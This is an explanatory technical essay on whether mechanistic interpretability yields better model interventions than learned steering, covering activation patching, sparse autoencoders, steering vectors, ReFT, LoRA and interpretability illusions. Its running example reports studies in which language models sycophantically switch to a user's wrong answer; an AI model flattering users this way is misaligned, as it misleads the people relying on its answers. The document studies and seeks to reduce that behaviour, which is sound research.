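# Does mechanistic interpretability yield better model interventions than learned steering?

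## Circuits, steering vectors and learned interventions

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the prompt, the weights set during training, and the activations, which are lists of numbers the network computes from the prompt as it runs. Researchers can change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt by altering the weights or the activations. One broad approach is to work out which parts of the network produce the behaviour and act on those parts. The other is to collect examples of the desired behaviour and use an optimisation procedure to find a change that produces it.

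Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's behaviour through its internal computations, working out which parts do what. Many of its practitioners hope that understanding a mechanism will make it easier to control, but that needs testing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that even a mechanism confirmed by experiments does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. An intervention fitted to examples might control the behaviour better without any account of the mechanism.

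Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the mechanism behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, multiple-choice science questions that it could answer correctly. Then they asked the same questions with an added remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. On about a third of the questions, at least one such remark flipped the model's answer. The team found a small group of components that carry the user's opinion to the point in the network where the model forms its answer. Switching these components off removed most of the sycophantic agreement, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

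In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) built training data that taught a model to keep a correct answer when the user objects without evidence. They used the data for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone. They also averaged the change that such objections cause in the model's activations, and used that average as a steering vector while it ran. Such training requires no theory of why the model gives in, but models that learned to resist unsupported objections often became worse at accepting real evidence. The two teams used different prompts and measures, so their results do not show which approach is better.

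### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, and at every token position it then keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds two contributions to it, one from a set of attention heads and one from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling steps,

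$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Because the layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every component's contribution. This makes it sensible to ask how much one component matters. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

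Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted and transformed mixture of their contents to the residual stream. Its query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what the head passes on. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. The components that Chen and colleagues switched off were heads that carry information about the user's opinion to the last position in the prompt.

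An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sigma(hW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The entries of $\sigma(hW_{\mathrm{in}})$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which determine when it is active, and a vector of output weights, which the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Researchers have linked MLPs in particular with the recall of facts. They can intervene on a layer, a head, a neuron or a set of weights, usually at chosen token positions.

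### Finding the parts responsible

The standard tool for localization, the search for the sites behind a behaviour, is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and saves the activations from one run. During the other run, the researcher replaces a single activation with its saved counterpart and checks how far the output moves. Chen and colleagues took the saved activations from the plain question and inserted them, one head at a time, into the run that contained the user's wrong opinion. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the answer it switched to. Their score for a patch is

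$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 on the plain question and −2 once the user has spoken. A patch that raises $\Delta$ from −2 to 1 scores 3/6, or one half.

Patching results depend on the choice of prompts. Heads that fetch whichever answer the model is about to give would also score highly in this experiment, although they are not specific to sycophancy. Chen and colleagues therefore built another prompt with no opinion in it and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, so that the model's letter changes because the right answer has moved. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both experiments, so they probably retrieve answers in general.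 A group of heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, so Chen and colleagues targeted these.

Ablation is cruder than patching because it removes a component's entire contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching between two closely matched prompts changes only the part of a head's output that differs between them, which here is the effect of the opinion. A head that scores highly under patching can still be a poor one to ablate if the model depends on it for something else.

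Both methods need a separate run for every component, which is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from gradients. Ma and colleagues scored each component $v$ as

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\big(v(f) - v(\varnothing)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right],$$

where $v(f)$ is the component's activation after the user's feedback, $v(\varnothing)$ is its activation without any feedback, and $m$ is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. The gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ tells the researcher how fast $m$ changes as $v$ changes, and a single backward pass through the network supplies it for all components at once. But the score treats the network as if it were linear, and so it can mislead when the change in $v$ is large. For this reason Ma and colleagues went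 on to patch the top-scoring components for real, and compared them with random sets of the same size. A comparison of this sort is a matched control.

Components found in this way and the connections between them make up a circuit. Circuits are usually tested for faithfulness. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, the researcher disables every connection outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Some circuits consist of heads and MLP layers and account for a model's performance on a set of prompts. Others trace the computation behind one answer to one prompt, often with units other than heads or neurons.

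### Sparse autoencoders

The reason for looking beyond neurons is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent many more concepts than an activation has dimensions, and so store them as overlapping directions that do not line up with individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to separate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write its two halves as

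$$z = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$ from $z$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity in $z$, for instance $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. Each entry is a feature, and its direction is its row in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, a vector of the same length as $x$.

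The SAE learns its features from a large body of unlabelled activations. The labels are added later, usually by a language model that describes what the texts activating a feature have in common. Turning up a feature labelled "apologies" may or may not make the model apologise.

### From steering vectors to LoRA

Among the ways of pushing a model towards a behaviour, the simplest to compute is the difference-in-means vector. The researcher collects activations $H^+$ from texts that have some property and $H^-$ from texts that lack it, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the result while the model runs. In the notation of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), whose *AXBENCH* is a benchmark for steering methods,

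$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha w.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. For sycophancy, Ma and colleagues averaged how activations changed after an unsupported objection, which gives a direction associated with giving in. Subtracting that direction should make the model less likely to give in. Any fixed vector added this way is a steering vector, and gradient descent can also find one. Wu and colleagues include a version that uses the same formula, $h + w$, but adjusts $w$ to make the desired replies more probable.

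With an SAE, the researcher can instead clamp a feature, that is, hold its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen first record the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then set entry $f$ of $z$ to $\alpha$, decode the edited list, and add $e$ back so that the SAE's own errors do not damage the model. Since the decoder is linear, most of the terms cancel and the whole procedure reduces to

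$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction. Clamping is thus a form of steering in which the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, lets the push depend on the activation in a richer way. The main version in *ReFT* (2024) is LoReFT:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The few rows of the matrix $R$, $r$ in total, define a small subspace of the activation. $Rh$ is the activation's current position in that subspace, and $Wh + b$ is a new position computed from the same activation. LoReFT moves the activation from $Rh$ to $Wh + b$ within the subspace and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Gradient descent fits $R$, $W$ and $b$ on examples of the desired output while the model's own weights stay fixed. The user still has to choose the layers and token positions, which the paper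 treats as settings to tune.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes weights. *LoRA* (2021) keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

with $B$ of size $d\times r$, $A$ of size $r\times k$, and $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

Editing weights and editing activations are closer than they look. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that LoRA, direct fine-tuning of a single layer and steering vectors all end up adding something to an activation:

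$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b,$$

where $h$ on the right is the layer's input and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. A steering vector uses only the constant term $\Delta b$, so every input gets the same push. LoRA uses only the term with $\Delta W = BA$, so the push varies with the input. The practical difference lies in how many numbers one has to fit. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a steering vector has 4,096 parameters and a LoReFT edit with $r = 4$ has about 33,000. LoRA with $r = 8$ on one square matrix has about 66,000, against nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. More parameters allow a more exact fit to the examples, and also leave more room to learn accidents of those examples.

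### Where the two approaches mix

Interpretability methods and trained methods overlap. A learned intervention usually means one whose parameters an optimiser has fitted to examples of the desired behaviour, and LoRA is the clearest example. SAEs are also optimised, but for reconstruction, without information about the behaviour that someone will later want to change. Even this distinction can blur, since Jørgensen and Hansen use labelled data to choose and label their features. A difference-in-means vector needs labelled examples of the behaviour but involves no optimisation beyond the choice of strength and layer.

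Zeroing attention heads fits no parameters, which makes it look like the purest mechanistic method, but Chen and colleagues still did a very small amount of selection on the target behaviour. They decided which heads to remove first by zeroing each one alone and adding up the model's accuracy with and without the user's opinion. LoReFT, a learned method, came from an interpretability experiment. Researchers had been testing whether a subspace encodes a concept by replacing an activation's position in it with the position from another input. LoReFT uses the same formula but learns the new position instead of taking it from another input.

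Other methods use analysis to choose where to intervene and data to learn what change to make. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a head's activation whether the model will give in, and then steering along the probes' directions at the heads where the signal is strongest. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) relied more on training in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, using a method they call pinpoint tuning. They scored every head by path patching, a variant of activation patching that holds all other components at their original values to measure only the head's direct effect on the output. About 4% of the heads had a notable influence on sycophantic replies. They then fine-tuned the highest-scoring heads and froze the rest of the model, aiming to correct the sycophancy without harming other abilities.

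In pinpoint tuning, mechanistic analysis determines which heads to train and gradient descent determines how their weights change, so either could contribute to a good result. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reruns the method and partially checks the choice of heads. Path patching selected 32 of 576 heads. Zeroing them left a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 after zeroing 32 random heads, so the selected heads matter for this behaviour. But testing whether they were also the right heads to train would require training 32 random heads in the same way and comparing the two models.

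## Where to intervene and which direction to push

Pinpoint tuning uses one procedure to pick the attention heads and another to change them, and most interventions divide up in a similar way. Let $h_s$ be the activation at a site $s$, meaning a particular component, layer and token position. A steering intervention replaces it with

$$h'_s = h_s + a\,v,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length one that gives the direction and $a$ is a number that gives the strength. The researcher has to choose $s$, $v$ and $a$, and a good reason for one choice may not be a reason for the others. With a difference-in-means vector, for instance, the examples determine $v$ and the researcher tunes $a$.

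One can change the location, direction or strength of steering and keep the other two. In 2026 researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra wrote a short program that edited some of the small model's MLP weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. Astra had noticed that the small model often got stuck in loops. Astra chose locations to steer, built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, and made the strength depend linearly on the current activation. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction and trained only the rule that sets the strength, which improved the results further. They also found that synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own output.

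Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, went further and removed the choice of direction. They multiplied the existing activation at each site by a learned number, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse the activation but cannot otherwise change its direction. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer and position, this takes 912 parameters, compared with 1,459,200 for a separate steering vector at every site. On two simple tasks, scaling did about as well as steering vectors at switching the model between a right and a wrong answer while leaving other tokens alone. When the team fitted the steering vectors several times, the directions differed each time, but the sites where the activations changed most in size were more stable. Evidently, many different directions can work at a given site.

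### What a patching score measures

A first-order approximation explains why. Let $m$ be the output measure the researcher cares about, for instance the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and let $g = \partial m/\partial h_s$ be its gradient at the site. For a small push,

$$m(h_s + a\,v) \approx m(h_s) + a\,(g\cdot v).$$

The gradient $g$ depends on the site and on everything the network does after it. The direction $v$ matters only through its dot product with $g$, so any $v$ that points partly along $g$ will move the output the right way. Among vectors of length one, the dot product is largest when $v = g/\lVert g\rVert$, which gives an effect of $a\lVert g\rVert$. A direction trained by gradient descent can move towards this optimum, although the same vector also has to work across many prompts.

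Activation patching fits the same formula. Suppose the activation is $h_s$ in the run the researcher changes and $\tilde h_s$ in the run that supplies the replacement. Putting $\tilde h_s$ in place of $h_s$ is the same as adding the difference $d = \tilde h_s - h_s$, so

$$\text{patching score} = m(h_s + d) - m(h_s) \approx g\cdot d.$$

This is the quantity that attribution patching computes for each component. The exact score uses the gradient's average over the whole path from $h_s$ to $\tilde h_s$,

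$$m(h_s + d) - m(h_s) = \left(\int_0^1 g(h_s + t\,d)\,dt\right)\cdot d,$$

and some methods estimate that average from a handful of points.

In either form, the score tests the site only along the direction in which the two natural runs differ. A low score can mean that the output is insensitive to the site, that the two runs barely differ there, or that they differ in a direction that does not affect the output. Only the first would make the site a bad place to steer. Causal tracing, the form of patching that researchers have used to look for stored facts, has the same limitation.

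Consider two sites with activations of just two numbers each. The natural difference is the same at both, but the gradients differ.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $g$ | (3, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Natural difference $d$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Patching score $g\cdot d$ | 3 | 1 |
| Best direction of length one | (1, 0) | about (0.24, 0.97) |
| Effect of a push of size 1 in that direction | 3 | about 4.1 |

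Patching ranks A well above B. But a researcher who is free to choose the direction can get a larger effect at B than at A, because the best direction at B gives $\sqrt{1^2+4^2}\approx 4.1$. The natural difference already points in the best direction at A, but at B it misses the second coordinate, which contributes about 3.9 of the 4.1.

The ranking of sites therefore depends on how researchers find directions. A difference-in-means vector is an average of natural differences, so a researcher who tried such vectors at both sites would choose A, in agreement with the patching result. A researcher who trained a vector at each site would choose B. Neither would be wrong, because patching measures how much of the difference between two particular runs passes through a site, while steerability is a measure of what a push there could do.

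### Pushes that use an unused pathway

The push at B gives the better result, but it changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both natural runs. That coordinate may vary on other prompts, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Or it may never vary, in which case the push puts the network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and the output changes through a pathway the model does not normally use.

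Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how this can mislead researchers. They studied the kind of patching that LoReFT grew out of, in which only the position along a chosen direction $v$ comes from another input:

$$h' = h + (\tilde p - p)\,v, \qquad p = v\cdot h, \quad \tilde p = v\cdot \tilde h.$$

Two conditions must hold for the patch to change the output as intended. The position along $v$ has to differ between the two prompts, and movement along $v$ has to affect the output. If $v$ represents a feature that the model really uses, it meets both. But a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated ones:

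$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The first part differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second can change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts. If the prompts differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction, then $\tilde p - p = \delta/\sqrt 2$, and

$$h' = h + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

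The patch has used a difference in one direction to push the activation along another, where there was no difference to transfer.

Suppose, for example, that a network has an input $x$ of 1 or −1, three hidden units that hold $(x, x, 0)$, and output weights $(1, 0, 2)$. The output equals $x$, and only the first unit contributes to it. Patching from $x=1$ into $x=-1$ along the direction that combines the second and third units equally changes the hidden units to $(-1, 0, 1)$ and the output to $-1+2=1$. The output flips even though the first unit, the only one the network uses without the patch, still holds −1. Judging by the output alone, the patched direction seems to be where the network keeps $x$.

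Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced a circuit in which some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect. DAS found a direction that appeared to encode the position even in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. A similar search also succeeded in an MLP with random weights, so the result depended more on the layer's location in the network than on anything the layer had learned.

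MLPs are prone to this because their hidden layer usually has several times as many dimensions as the residual stream. The output matrix must therefore map many hidden directions to zero, which disconnects them from the layer's output. It can also write to almost any direction in the residual stream, including ones that later layers read but this layer doesn't normally write to. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer. DAS found a direction there for the same position information, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. An edit could therefore change a fact at a layer that never stored it, which may be why causal tracing has not predicted where fact edits succeed.

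Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attributed the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had considered another explanation, that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel and the patch disturbs only one of them. They thought this unlikely because such a pair would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

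### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues (2025) describe this problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. An intervened activation is divergent if it falls outside the set that natural inputs of the intended kind produce. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour under the intervention. Some divergence is harmless because it does not affect what the rest of the network computes. Divergence that activates a hidden pathway can do harm by supporting a false account of how the model works or by causing changes in behaviour that appear only in other contexts.

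Telling the two apart is hard, since nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real model succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added units that compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP and $b$ is slightly larger than $u\cdot x$ ever gets on the test prompts. The units output zero on all of those prompts, so the model answers as before, but an intervention can push $u\cdot x$ past the threshold. Liu and Chen then ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and off. If it produced the intended answer only with them on, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

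Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign in Liu and Chen's test, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the intervention should switch "he" to "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking push change the prediction, while the natural route often needs a larger one.

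Their own test looks further along the network. They rerun the intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows in natural runs that give the same answer. If $\Delta$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\Delta_{\text{held}}$ is its value in the rerun, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)\,(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\Delta|}.$$

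A high score means that the decision depended on neurons outside their usual range. The score worked well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00, when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In that case, the AUROC on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70, and variants that account for combinations helped only sometimes.

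Trained directions often went through the planted pathways. Liu and Chen ran DAS on models whose planted pathways the range test could detect. On the "he" or "she" task, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes drew more than half of their decision margin from a planted pathway. On a grammar task, where the natural signal was stronger, the share of such successes was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen also tried penalizing unnatural activity later in the network, but only in GPT-2. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty cut the share from nearly all successes to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

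Planted pathways show what can happen, but it is less clear how often it happens in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most natural directions in Qwen2.5-7B, and 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task looked suspicious. But the check for out-of-range neurons had caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway kept every neuron within range, so hidden pathways of that sort could be common but undetected.

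How much this matters depends on the purpose. As Liu and Chen note, someone who claims only that a direction is sufficient to control a behaviour may accept unnatural activity in the process. The extra effect at site B would still count as control, but it would not be evidence that the model normally computes the behaviour there. It would also give less assurance about untested prompts, where the normally unused pathway might do something else. The same doubt would apply to an optimised edit that worked at randomly chosen attention heads.

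### Directions that predict and directions that control

Interpretability methods can also choose a poor direction. Many find directions by testing what an activation reveals about the input or the coming output. A linear probe, for instance, learns a vector $p$ such that $p\cdot h$ separates examples with a property from examples without it. The best $p$ for this depends on how activations vary across examples, but the effect of pushing along $p$ is $a\,(g\cdot p)$, which depends on how later layers use the activation. The disconnected direction in the patching illusion is the extreme case, since it can predict the property perfectly even though pushing along it doesn't change the output.

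Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, called this mismatch the predict/control discrepancy. Several studies had already reported that the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best for steering it. A probe may simply have picked up a side effect of the property. Wattenberg and Viégas added another possible cause, which is that a network may store the same concept in several directions at once. Imagine a layer that copies information from the previous token into the current one. If $t_i$ is the activation at position $i$, the layer outputs

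$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1},$$

where the matrix $A$ rotates the copied information so that it does not collide with what is already there. If $v_{\text{tox}}$ stands for toxic content in the current token, then $A v_{\text{tox}}$ stands for toxic content in the previous one. An SAE would probably list the two as separate features.

Now suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word. The probe will find $A v_{\text{tox}}$, because any toxicity lies in the words before it. It may predict toxic continuations very well. But subtracting $A v_{\text{tox}}$ while the model writes might do little if the next word depends more on the current token than on the previous one. The most effective change would more likely be

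$$t' - c_1 v_{\text{tox}} - c_2 A v_{\text{tox}},$$

with two different strengths that the researcher can find only by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as a plausible picture rather than an established one.

A model component can also be better suited to steering than to detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual MLP neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but their output weights worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. A neuron has separate input and output weights, so it need not be equally good at detection and steering.

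Steering vectors can also be hard to interpret as concepts. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector works by adding its concept to the activation, the matching feature should be among the largest in the decomposition, but it appeared in the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors may work in some other way, or the SAE may divide up and label concepts in a way that does not match the vectors.

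How well a direction separates positive from negative examples still gives some indication of how well it will steer. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked better on datasets where the activations of positive and negative examples were further apart, and where the difference between them pointed in a more consistent direction across pairs. Clean separation is therefore a reason to try a direction, but only an intervention can show that it steers.

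In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) ran such interventions with SAE features, probes and the logit lens, which converts an activation into scores for output tokens. They tried to make four models mention simple topics such as coffee or San Francisco. The logit lens generally did best. This fits the first-order formula, because a logit-lens direction is tied to the words it makes more likely, and the goal here was to produce those words. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' weakness to misleading correlations and the SAE features' weakness to bad labels.

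### How site, direction and strength interact

The three choices are separate, but each changes what the others do. The site affects the path a push takes to the output. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied this for refusal, a model's tendency to decline a request. It compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, one fitted to predict desired replies and the other to favor some replies over others. All three acted at the same layer but pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

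Cheng and colleagues traced how each vector worked by treating the steered and unsteered versions of the model as the two runs in a patching experiment. They scored every connection after the steering layer with the path-averaged gradient, then looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the vector's effect. For the difference-in-means vector, this circuit contained about a tenth of the connections in each of three models. In the two models where they compared all three vectors, the circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

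The first-order formula suggests how such different vectors could have so much in common. They all pass through the same later layers, and each needs only some component along the gradient. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other. Cheng and colleagues also found that the vectors' most important entries overlapped more than chance would predict.

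The steering vector affected the attention heads mainly through the information they pass on, rather than where they attend. When the team held every attention weight at its unsteered value, the steering effect fell by only 8.83% on average. When they did the same to the information the heads pass on, it fell by 64%. This is partly because the steering vector was present at every token position and a head's attention weights add up to one. Whatever the head attends to, its output includes the same extra term, roughly $a\,vW_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Removing just this direct term reduced the steering effect by 47%, and removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45%.

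These results cover one concept and one steering layer in each model. They suggest that the trained vectors shared a pathway with the simple average. Because the circuits come from steered runs, they don't show whether the model uses the same pathway when it refuses without steering.

The same strength value can mean very different things in different methods, so Bhalla and colleagues matched interventions by how far they moved the activation relative to its size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that strength can also change which behaviour an intervention produces. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four strengths he applies.

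The first-order formula can't explain this. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients for two tasks, the formula gives effects of $a\,(g_1\cdot v)$ and $a\,(g_2\cdot v)$. Doubling the strength $a$ should double both effects and keep their ratio the same, so changing the strength should never swap one task for the other. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Under the formula, the sum should have produced a mixture of the first two.

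According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In one common version, a longer vector means more of the concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt's experiments produced counterexamples to both claims. He optimised his vectors to violate them, so the results do not show that an ordinary steering vector would, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. His vectors could be called unnatural, like a push through a hidden pathway, but he argues that averages of activations and SAE directions are not obviously natural either, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. In practice, a vector tested at one strength may do something quite different at another, even at the same site and in the same direction.

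## What results would count for or against interpretability

Researchers can use mechanistic analysis to choose where to intervene, choose a direction, limit the damage an intervention causes, or make up for missing labels. Analysis might help with one of these and not the others, so it makes sense to split the claim that interpretability yields better interventions into four separate claims.

| Claim | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
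|---|---|---|
| Site claim: analysis finds better places to intervene than random choice, a simple sweep or training | The same trained intervention works better at the sites the analysis picks than at random sites or the best site from a sweep | The same trained intervention works as well at random sites |
| Direction claim: directions found by interpretability steer at least as well as learned ones at the same site | On new prompts, an SAE feature's direction steers as well as a trained vector in the same layer | The trained vector steers reliably better |
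| Side-effect claim: interventions based on mechanism do less collateral damage for the same effect | When both interventions change the target behaviour equally, the mechanistic one costs less accuracy and fluency | The learned intervention achieves the same change with as little damage or less |
| Missing-label claim: interpretability allows interventions where no training examples separate wanted from unwanted behaviour | Researchers recognise an unwanted cue inside the model and remove it, and the model then does better on examples where the cue misleads | A learning method with the same data and the same human help does as well |

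Localization takes work, and that work is wasted if intervening at random sites does as well, so a tie there would refute the site claim. A tie with a learned direction would not refute the direction claim, because the direction found through interpretability may still be worth having if it comes with a correct account of what it represents.

Whether interpretability appears to find better sites for intervention can depend on the kind of intervention and on the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) compared attention heads chosen with probes to random heads. The chosen heads did much better with difference-in-means vectors, but random heads often did just as well with a trained edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with the success of fact edits in two models that write by filling in masked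 tokens. Across layers, the two measures had a correlation of 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers.

The missing-label claim applies when the training data doesn't show which features a model should ignore. Suppose every positive film review in a training set comes from one website and every negative review from another. A classifier may learn to recognise the website, and no example in the set shows that it shouldn't. A researcher who finds the features for the website could switch them off. But choosing which features to remove takes human judgement, which adds information that the training set lacks. A fair comparison would therefore give learned steering equivalent help, such as an instruction to ignore the website.

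### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers should give both interventions the same labelled data, tuning effort and number of parameters, and test them on the same held-out prompts. When comparing side effects, they should also adjust the interventions to have the same effect on the target behaviour.

Labelled data are easy to miscount, because researchers often use labels to pick an SAE feature, and patching needs specially designed pairs of prompts. Unequal tuning can also skew the comparison. A researcher who tries ten strengths at each of 30 layers has 300 chances of a lucky result, against one for a rival method left at its default settings. The number of parameters matters especially for the site claim, because a trained edit of 32 heads can fit the examples more closely than an edit of 16, wherever the heads are.

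Side effects usually grow with steering strength, so almost any method has small side effects if it barely changes the behaviour. Suppose one vector makes 40% of replies polite and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while another makes 80% polite and lowers it by 3 points. To compare their side effects fairly, we would have to weaken the second vector until it also makes 40% of replies polite. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe losses from steering with features but tested only one strength, so a weaker setting might have done less harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead plotted a curve of effect against side effects for each method with adjustable strength.

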